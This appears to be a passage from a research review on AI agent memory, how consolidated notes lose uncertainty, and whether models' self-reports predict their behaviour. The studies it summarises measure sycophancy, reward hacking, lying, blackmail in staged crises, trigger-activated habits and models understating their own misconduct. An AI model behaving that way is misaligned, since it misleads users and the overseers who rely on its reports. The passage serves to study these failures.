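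| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 5 ended four puzzles above its score without memory, although Zhang and colleagues' caption says that every model ended at or below that baseline. Measuring the fall from each model's best score also exaggerates it, because the highest of several noisy results is usually partly luck. GPT-5.5's best was only one puzzle above its score without memory. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem and shows that, after 400 steps of managing its own memory, one model scored higher, one scored the same and two scored lower.

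Long prompts don't explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues lengthened prompts to about 790,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) by adding unrelated puzzles, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Rewriting and raw episodes

A memory update can do damage in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson, its old lessons may bias the new ones, or it may spoil an old lesson by editing it. Zhang and colleagues tested these by restricting what GPT-5.4 could see or do at each update. They measured its score on ARC-AGI puzzles after 400 updates, with one solution per update. Without memory, it scored 38.6 per cent.

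| What the model did at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its lessons freely | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, saw the old ones, couldn't change them | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, couldn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

All three kinds of damage seem real. Even lessons the model wrote without seeing or changing any old ones did worse than the raw solutions, so it had lost something in the first rewriting. Hiding the old lessons raised accuracy by 20 points, and being able to delete lessons also helped. The benefit of forbidding edits alone is less certain, because the first row varied by almost seven points between runs and the three middle rows have no error bars.

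An agent that does better with memory than without it has benefited from its experience, but only a comparison with the raw trajectories shows whether the lessons it wrote added anything. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52 per cent of tasks with no memory, 91 per cent with raw trajectories in its prompt and between 57 and 75 per cent with three published methods for writing lessons. Lessons sometimes work better than raw trajectories. On AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74 per cent with the lessons from one method and 66 per cent with all the raw trajectories.

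Zhang and colleagues also report that agents do far better when they can choose whether to consolidate, and that they then keep mostly raw episodes. But in ten repeated runs in their appendix, the choice had no consistent advantage. With one solution per update, agents scored 49 per cent with the choice and 43 per cent without it. The scores were 40 and 48 per cent respectively with eight solutions, and 55 and 59 per cent with 32. Larger batches helped more than choice, probably because the model could identify which puzzles belonged together before it wrote a rule.

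A lesson can become false when the model groups different kinds of cases together. When the model had to consolidate at every step, it often combined puzzles of different types into one rule. A lesson can also become false by losing its conditions. An early set of ScienceWorld lessons recommended using an oven to heat ice cream if the stove was broken. Another ScienceWorld lesson recommended "a lighter, fire source, or oven" for changing the state of any food or substance, although some of those tasks require freezing.

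A single bad rule can have a large effect. In WebShop, one stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" instead of buying. In one test, deleting it cut those clicks from 421 to 181 and raised purchases from 14 to 21.

Lee and colleagues' results support the idea that the main problem is rewriting the lessons, not the lessons themselves. Their program wrote up to three lessons per run and never edited or merged them. With these lessons, the agent averaged 87.0 per cent across eight sets of tasks, compared with 79.5 per cent without memory. A method that kept revising one list of rules averaged 80.3 per cent, though it also differed in other ways.

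### How "I inferred" becomes "it is so"

Zhang and colleagues tried to compensate for a damaged set of lessons with a program that searches for better prompts. It raised accuracy from 47.9 to 66.3 per cent. The best prompt added a caution that the lessons lacked, telling the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

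Rewriting a reflection can easily remove the doubt it expressed. After the failed click on the expense form, a careful agent might write "The page did not change, so I suspect the submit button is broken". A summary could shorten this to "The submit button is broken", which no longer shows that the agent was guessing.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how such wording affects what a model accepts. An agent decided whether to approve requests from a person named Alice, using a stored note about her access level. The note was always false, and only its wording changed. Given a flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly approved 81 per cent of requests. Given a statement that she was "probably" one, two Claude models approved none and the other three approved between 24 and 40 per cent.

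Naming a source made little difference. When "a user states" came before the claim, four of the five models approved about as many requests as before, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 approved fewer. Adding "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five. So the models responded mainly to how certain the sentence sounded.

In their explanations, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 ignored the word "reportedly" in all 19 approvals that Kwon examined for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 that nobody had verified the claim, but still approved the request. It acted as if it believed the note while expressing doubt about it, so a test of belief should look at both what a model writes and what it does.

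Kwon then tested how memory software stores an uncertain remark. Two products that extract facts from conversations turned the remark into a flat statement in all five phrasings he tried. A store that saved every message word for word kept the doubt. Telling the extracting model to preserve uncertainty cut wrong approvals from 45 to 10 per cent without stopping the agent from acting on statements that had been confident from the start. Wording the claim itself as uncertain worked more reliably than labelling a confident sentence "unverified".

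Kwon's remarks came from users, not from an agent's inferences about its own experience. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) provide the closest evidence on a model's own guesses in *The Personalization Mirage*. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and had each model update a profile of that person over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended with more than 120 inferred attributes each. The five models that added the most attributes removed between 0.4 and 5 per cent of their inferred attributes per round. Even at 5 per cent, about 70 per cent of those inferred in the first round would still be in the profile at the eighth.

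Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. In the second round, GPT-5.5 inferred that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle". It kept this inference in the seventh round, when the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

This pilot had only two invented users, and its prompt told the models to keep earlier attributes, so it probably overstates how reluctant they are to revise. Two smaller models replaced 70 to 82 per cent of their profile each round despite the same instruction. The attributes describe a user, so they are beliefs about the environment. Whether an agent's guesses about itself last as long remains untested.

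Another result from Sun and colleagues suggests that the models could keep better track of their evidence. When the models were asked to list their inferences and link each one to its evidence, a judge model marked 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences as incorrect. When they wrote something for the user, such as a description of the user's home, the judge found that 35 to 49 per cent of their claims went beyond the evidence. Some of this gap comes from the tasks, since nobody can describe an unseen home without inventing details. But a memory system could prompt the model for its evidence each time it saves a note.

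### Reality monitoring

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or from one's own mind. According to the theory of Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye, people judge this partly by what the memory contains. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and context, while memories of imagined ones tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. People still often mistake something they imagined for something they perceived. Dixit and colleagues describe confabulated reflections as the same kind of failure.

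An agent might write "The submit button is broken" after reading an error message or after guessing. The note contains no sights or sounds, so the agent can later tell which it was only from the original wording and any record of the source, and consolidation tends to remove both.

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open-weight models a test designed for people. In some trials, the model read a pair of words and copied the second. In others, it read one word and made up the second. The model then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had made it up.

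When asked who had produced a word straight after it appeared, every model recognised all of its own words. The models then completed a whole block of word pairs before being asked about any of them. Without feedback, they correctly attributed 76 per cent of the words they had been given but only 38 per cent of those they had made up, mistaking most of their own words for someone else's.

Those two figures average 57 per cent, not far above chance, so most of the models could barely tell where a word came from, and they tended to answer "external". An agent with this bias would tend to treat its own guesses as information from its environment. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did much better than the rest.

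After the delay, the models were about as confident when wrong as when right. Telling them after each answer whether it was correct removed the gap between the two kinds of word, but it also led one small model to give systematically reversed answers. With this feedback, Llama 3.3 became slightly more accurate but tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

The six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and single words are much simpler than an agent's notes. The researchers also left the maximum prompt length at their software's default. If the conversations exceeded it, the models would have been guessing about words that were no longer in their prompts. That would weaken the result as a test of the models' abilities, though agents whose programs trim old text have the same problem.

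A program can remove this guesswork by recording where each note came from. WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' memory system, links every lesson to a summary of the run behind it and to the raw trajectory. The prompt instructs the agent to open these records when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. In the text-based environments, the agent opened them in 22 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones.

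With such a link, an agent that read "The submit button is broken" could open the old trajectory and find a single click and an unchanged page. Across the eight sets of tasks, average performance was 90.2 per cent with linked lessons and 87.0 per cent with the same lessons alone. Failures on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent. The agent with links was also told to check them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the instruction.

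## How well self-descriptions predict behaviour

An agent can check the note "The submit button is broken" by opening the trajectory it came from. A self-description such as "I admit my mistakes" is harder to check because it covers hundreds of occasions and the agent may have written it without consulting a record of any of them. Researchers have tested such statements by collecting self-reports (models' answers to questions about their own behaviour, abilities or internal states) and then measuring what the models do.

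An accurate self-report doesn't prove self-knowledge. Suppose a model reports that it tailors its advice to the facts a user provides, and its logs show that it does. Nearly all current models do this, so the model could have reached the right answer by learning from its training text what AI assistants are like and assuming that it was typical.

Two comparisons can help distinguish self-knowledge from a general theory of AI assistants. In the generic-agent control, researchers ask a model the same question about itself and about AI agents in general. If its answers about itself reflect information specific to that model, they should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. In the other comparison, researchers check whether a model's self-report fits its own behaviour better than it fits other models' behaviour.

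### Nine kinds of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made both comparisons. Their nine evaluations measured how often a model:

- treats people differently by demographic group
- misuses a tool under pressure
- answers exam questions correctly
- abandons a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy)
- picks a wrong answer because it earns more points (reward hacking)
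- breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- hands that customer over to human staff
- lies under pressure
- blackmails, leaks documents or lets someone die in an invented company crisis

They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each of the last three ran once with reasoning and once without, making twelve entries in total.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is one exam subject, such as law or chemistry, with 20 questions. The model answers, the user insists on a different option, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model then gives up. The model also predicts this rate for each subject. The model's score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, which is +1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.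 A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. The correlation doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so Blandfort and Pawar measured that separately.

Even a perfect predictor would score below +1, because the measured rates are noisy. With 20 questions, a true rate of 30 per cent will often be measured as 20 or 40 per cent. Blandfort and Pawar used simulations to estimate the highest correlation possible given this noise, which they call the noise ceiling. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation in which noise outweighed signal or the model never showed the behaviour. That left 93 of the 108 combinations.

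In one published example from the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way 0 per cent of the time in a certain subject, and predicted the same for a capable AI assistant. It also predicted 0 per cent for itself in every other subject, so its predictions did not show where it was most likely to give way. When Llama saw the exact questions and objections, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at +0.20. The other models' average rates of giving way, which can be computed without asking Llama anything, correlated with Llama's rates at +0.37.

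The averages over all models and evaluations show a similar pattern.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, model asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model's own measured rates in other conditions, read by the model | +0.19 |
| The same measured rates, read by an outside analyst | +0.28 |
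| Exact test items, model asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, model asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, other models' average answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the test items helped, but asking the model about itself rather than about a generic agent did not. With the items in view, the difference between the self-report and the generic-agent control was −0.03 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03), so any advantage from asking about the self is probably small.

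The score of +0.35 for other models' self-reports makes models seem to know less about themselves than they do, because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging removes random error that a single model's answers still contain. A fairer comparison correlates each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with the behaviour of each other model. Those correlations were +0.27 and +0.25, so a model's description of itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own.

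The wording of the questions doesn't explain the result either. In the original control, the description of the situation still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have answered about itself. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions without "you" and changed only the subject of the final question. The difference was then +0.01 with a description alone and −0.01 with the test items.

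### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge about behaviour that all models share. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model:

model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour / noise ceiling)²

For example, if a model's rates correlate at 0.89 with the other models' average and the ceiling is 0.94, the share is about 10 per cent.

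For exam accuracy the share was about 4 per cent, because the models found the same subjects hard, so failing to find self-knowledge there means little. For breaking the airline's rules it was about 97 per cent, so a model that knew itself could have done much better than a general theory. On that evaluation, plain self-reports scored +0.01 and self-reports with the test items scored +0.11. But only seven conditions could be scored, and the model saw only how each conversation opened. A long conversation is hard to predict from its opening, even with good self-knowledge.

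Models might also be able to predict their behaviour but misreport it when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model reads a list of behaviours and reports only how many it would show. A second list leaves out the sensitive behaviour, and the difference between the two counts gives a predicted rate for that behaviour without the model having to admit to it. Across four evaluations and the six smaller models, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. This is evidence against misreporting under direct questioning as the explanation, though a model could also misreport a count.

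### The flattering shift

Models made more favourable predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they could see the test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

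In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72 per cent of their answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of their answers about agents in general. A model tended to state a policy ("I would not") when asked about itself, and was more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about agents in general.

Describing the misconduct more explicitly made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite initially predicted that it would show the reward-hacking behaviour 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

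Models' descriptions of themselves can be flattering and still be more accurate than their less flattering estimates for agents in general. For reward hacking, their plain self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, whereas their estimates for agents in general were 31 points too high. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question, which asks about agents in general, with the test items included, as the best calibrated. Its errors cancelled out better, which removed most of the tendency to understate misbehaviour and left an average bias of −2 points, compared with −9 for the self-report. But individual estimates were no more accurate, with a typical error of 24 points for the generic question and 23 for the self-report.

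### Reading one's own record

An agent with a memory store can read about its past behaviour, so tests that gave models such a record are especially relevant. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates in some conditions and had it predict the rest. This raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.19. When they gave the same records and the model's name to an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, it scored +0.28.

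Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five, because Claude Sonnet 4 might simply be better at reading data than some of the models it was compared with. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another's. The useful information was in the record, and a model had no advantage in interpreting its own.

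### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models' self-reports weren't clearly better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing sizes, the frontier models' plain self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models'. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a useful improvement remains possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to have better self-reports (correlation +0.48), but chance could explain a correlation of that size in so small a group.

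Reasoning improved the self-predictions of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro when they could see the test items. It improved their predictions about agents in general even more, which suggests that it helped their analysis of the items rather than their self-knowledge. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, which left no variation to predict. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models were well behaved or had recognised that they were being tested.

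### Training a model on its own behaviour

A model that lacks self-knowledge might acquire it through training. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned each of four models on its own measured bias towards saying yes. They measured this bias as how much more often a model endorsed something when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The bias varies widely between models, so a general theory of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

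Each training example listed several questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes to. The correct answer was the model's measured rate. The table gives correlations on 40 question categories left out of training, followed by the average change in the yes-bias itself.

| Model | Prediction before training | Prediction after, against new behaviour | Prediction after, against old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
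|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed the behaviour they were learning to predict. A model can therefore learn to describe accurately how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar give Llama as the main example because its behaviour changed most, but in their table Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old. Qwen is the model whose predictions fit its old behaviour better.

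The gains were also narrow. Self-reports improved in all four models on the demographic evaluation, but self-reports about exam accuracy and sycophancy did not improve consistently. In three of the models, part of the demographic improvement came from the models becoming more typical, which made a general theory more accurate. Two of the four demographic gains also rest on measurements that Blandfort and Pawar excluded elsewhere as too noisy.

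They also trained models to predict features of their reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. This raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 74 per cent, but raised the correlation for its self-reports about general tendencies only from +0.18 to +0.19. A model's ability to predict its next reply, or to detect something about its internal state, is therefore not evidence that it knows its habits.

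### A questionnaire written for language models

Much of the earlier research gave models personality questionnaires written for people. If a model's extraversion score fails to predict its behaviour, that may be because extraversion is a poor way to describe a language model. To rule out this explanation, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours on which models are known to differ. One is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for."

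Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (refusing and being cautious), boldness and verbosity. The models then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests. Three language models judged all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
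|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports bore little relation to the human ratings. The failure is clearest for guardedness, because people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded than average.

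The models' self-descriptions were consistent across runs, with scores from the first 15 runs correlating with scores from the last 15 at .965 or higher for every trait. An agent's repeating the same self-description is therefore not evidence that the description is true. The consistency also depended on the type of question, since the models' rankings on items that described a situation and offered four possible responses were unrelated to their rankings on agree-or-disagree items (a correlation of −.07). Some of the gap between self-report and behaviour may come from the questionnaire format, because the behaviour was measured in open conversation.

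On responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people. The difference was statistically significant in a single test, but with 25 models it could still be noise. If it is real, a system that uses one model to check another's self-description could approve a claim that people would reject. Adding more model judges wouldn't help if they all applied the same standard for responsiveness.

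### Everyday tasks

Both studies described so far relied mainly on exam questions, staged temptations or short conversations. In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, with a simulated user, web search and a tool for running code. A judge model labelled each trajectory on 23 axes, such as when the agent asked questions and how it responded to criticism. When at least two of three human annotators agreed on a label, the judge's label matched theirs in 84 per cent of cases.

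Fourteen of the models also answered one multiple-choice question per axis, ten times each. They were told to report what they usually did, not what an ideal assistant should do. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the axes, compared with 33.3 per cent for random choices.

The self-reports matched other models' behaviour almost as well. When Song and colleagues compared each self-report with the behaviour of the other 13 models, it matched on 48.7 per cent of the axes. The match with the model's own behaviour was 2.2 percentage points higher, or about half an axis out of 23.

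Some of the largest errors were flattering. Models chose "Names its own mistake, unsupported assumption, or omission and corrects it" in 96 per cent of their answers about criticism, but did so in only 23 per cent of the relevant trajectories. They also reported asking the user questions both before and after their first answer far more often than they did so (91 against 16 per cent). Other errors were unflattering. In 68 per cent of answers, models reported applying the user's requirements inconsistently, but they did so only 27 per cent of the time. The flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar found for misconduct therefore doesn't extend to every working habit.

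Three models seem to be exceptions to the generic pattern. Claude Opus 5's self-report matched its own behaviour on 57 per cent of the axes and other models' behaviour on 32 per cent. The same gap was 18 points for GPT-5.6 Terra and 10 for Claude Sonnet 5. These gaps may be signs of real self-knowledge in some newer models, but the comparison is flawed because it keeps the self-report fixed and varies the model whose behaviour it is compared with. Any model that behaves like the popular picture of a good assistant will therefore appear to know itself.

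On the uncertainty axis, all 14 models said every time that they present one likely conclusion and acknowledge its uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 did this in 74 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9 per cent, so Opus's self-report was much more accurate even though Gemini's was identical. To see how much of Opus's advantage is self-knowledge, researchers could score the other models' self-reports against Opus's behaviour. If those fit equally well, the advantage comes from how Opus behaves.

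### Where self-reports carried some signal

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's self-reports improved predictions of its behaviour that were based on the average behaviour of other models. Plain self-reports added nothing measurable. Self-reports with the exact test items added a little, a correlation of +0.12 after removing what the average already explained. Most of this gain came from the demographic and sycophancy evaluations. It may reflect some self-knowledge, or features of the items that affect many models but that this particular average did not capture.

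Asking for a comparison also helped. When the model chose which of two situations was more likely to bring out a behaviour, the average correlation was +0.22, compared with +0.04 when it stated a rate. On tool misuse, direct questions produced flat denials and a correlation of zero, while comparisons scored +0.21. A model can rank two situations without predicting that it would misbehave in either. The comparisons might also draw on general knowledge, so the higher correlations don't show that the model was describing itself.

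Some models rated themselves as least sycophantic in the subjects where they were most sycophantic. A researcher who had already measured the behaviour could reverse these ratings and use them, but an agent that read one in its own memory would be misled.

Verbosity was the exception in Contreras's questionnaire. Self-reports correlated at .40 with human ratings, about 71 per cent of the maximum possible given the reliability of the measurements. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 25 models, and its confidence interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (.12), so it may reflect unrequested extras, such as offers of further help, more than length. Ease of observation alone does not explain the exception, since guardedness is also easy to observe and self-reports of it failed completely. Contreras suggests that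 training encourages models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave.

### Self-descriptions in an agent's memory

None of these studies tested a note that an agent stored and read later. Models answered questions, usually without any record of their past behaviour in the prompt. The results apply most directly to a self-description that an agent writes without consulting its trajectories, such as "I always check with the user first". Such a note would probably describe another agent about as accurately as the one that wrote it. A note about misconduct would probably also understate it.

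A note like "I often misclick", written after 30 misses in 100 clicks, has much better support because it summarises a record. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, reading a record helped models, but they were no better at interpreting their own record than another model's. An agent therefore has no special authority on what its log shows, and another model could write the entry or a program could count the misses. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model able to search its behavioural record could describe itself accurately without introspection, but they did not build such a system.

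The flattering shift could also distort how agents explain failures, since an agent that underestimates how often it misclicks is too ready to blame the button, as the earlier calculation showed. But the shift mainly concerned misconduct, and misclicks come from a lack of skill. The evidence on skill is mixed. The models' self-reports of exam accuracy were 8 points too low, even though they rated themselves above agents in general, while the agents Kaddour and colleagues studied greatly overestimated their success. It is therefore unclear whether an agent's notes about its everyday skills will be too generous or too harsh.

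A stored self-description can also change the behaviour it describes. For each of the 23 axes, Song and colleagues added an instruction to Gemma 4 31B's prompt telling it to adopt the behaviour it showed least often. The average frequency of these behaviours rose from 4 to 23 per cent. Heavy use of emoji and other symbols rose from 17 to 98 per cent, but thorough citation of sources rose only from 4 to 7 per cent.

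A note such as "I cite my sources" may affect an agent's behaviour less than an instruction would. Still, some self-descriptions could become true because the agent reads them, while others stay false however often they appear in the prompt. To separate a note's accuracy from its influence, an evaluator would have to measure the behaviour with and without the note.

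## What models can correctly report about themselves

A model that misjudges its own habits may still know some things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence would not. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour.

Researchers have looked for privileged access in models' reports about their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that a different model did just as well when given the same prompt and sentence. Models also tended to report a low temperature when the prompt had asked for a "factual"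 sentence, so they were probably reasoning from the text. The earlier paper's definition of introspection doesn't require privileged access, so the two papers disagree partly about what the word means.

### Trained habits

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions about its own replies with another model's predictions about them. They showed the first model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence, and asked about one property of the reply it would give, such as the second character. They fine-tuned it on many such questions, then fine-tuned a different model on the same number of questions about the first model's replies. Both then had to predict properties of the first model's replies to new kinds of prompt.

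Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies better than Llama did, at 49.4 per cent against 36.6 per cent, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent as it was given more examples. Before they were trained to make these predictions, though, the models did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

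Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it on any new questions about itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

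*Looking Inward* suggests that the model may simulate itself, working out its reply and then reporting the property it was asked about. Another model can't do this because its weights are different. Self-simulation would also explain why the method failed for properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. The model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared in the test of sycophancy. After training, Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under questioning with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

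In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can describe a general habit it has just learned. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to always choose the riskier option in 500 multiple-choice questions about money and other prizes, and another copy to always choose the safer option. The training text never described the habit or used words like "risk".

When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the risk-seeking copy answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97 per cent of the time. The other copy always answered "cautious", and the original GPT-4o most often answered "balanced". All three had presumably learned the same general picture of AI assistants, so that picture can't explain why their answers differed.

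Whether this is privileged access depends on whom the model is compared with. Anyone who had read the 500 training questions could give the same description, so it isn't introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes whatever follows from the training data. But a user who had seen only the conversation could not have known what the model reported. The user is the more relevant comparison for an agent's notes, because the people who read them have rarely seen the training data.

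The trained habit also changed what the models reported about other people. When a user asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking copy, with no evidence about her, tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than itself. Wu and colleagues saw a similar spread to their invented person, Jordan. Betley and colleagues nearly eliminated the spread in their model by adding training questions about six other people, with the answers an ordinary GPT-4o would give. The model still described itself as risk-seeking but gave ordinary answers about other people, even those who weren't in the training data.

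Models may be able to describe their own habits without a general ability to examine them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reproduced this self-description with the simplest possible add-on to a model's weights, and recovered the full effect by adding a single vector to the model's internal activity. One small change may therefore produce both a model's risky choices and its description of itself as "bold".

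The models' knowledge of their habits was also incomplete. A model trained to behave differently only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt could sometimes recognise that it had such a habit, but it couldn't give an example of the trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues try to improve such reports by training on them directly. They implant known behaviours, such as downplaying medical problems, in copies of a model so that they have correct answers to train the reports on.

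### Concepts planted in a model's activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models notice direct changes to their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. To represent a concept such as bread, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. He then added the result to the model's activations during another conversation, which introduced the concept without changing the text. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

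A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection, named the concept and noticed the injection before mentioning the word. The last condition excludes cases where the model merely noticed its own strange output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when concepts were injected at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, and injecting concepts didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

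The text of the prompt was the same with and without the injection, so reading it could not have revealed the answer. But Opus failed in most trials. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Opus denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even its successful reports contained details that nobody could verify, such as Orion "appearing vividly" when the concept was constellations.

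Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an agent's situation. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's own reply. In the next turn, Opus typically disowned the word as an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the activations before the reply, Opus was more likely to accept the word as intended. Its answer seems to have depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. An agent that reads its own note a week later can't draw on the activations that led to it, because the memory store keeps only the text.

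Other researchers have found that open models can also detect planted concepts, but the models were worse at naming them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of the trials with usable answers and Llama in 32 per cent, with no false alarms. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent and Llama in at most 13 per cent. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but often make up what it was.

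Lederman and Mahowald's control questions show that the effect is fragile. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where this problem was small, it reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But at such settings it answered "yes" more often to the question about its own injected thoughts than to any control question, so Lederman and Mahowald still regard the effect as real.

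*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that the yes-or-no question is useless in small models, because planting a concept raises the chance of "yes" just as much for control questions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and asking the model to give the position or answer "none". A general lean towards "yes" can't help a model pick the right position, and guessing among the ten would be right 10 per cent of the time. The figures below are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, except in the last column.

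| Model | Right position named | Correct "none" when nothing was planted | Correct "none" with the worst labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so accuracy on an arbitrary concept would be lower, but all three models located the change far more often than expected by chance. The last column gives reason for caution in practical use, since just shuffling the digits that labelled the positions made Llama report a change in 87 per cent of the trials that had none.

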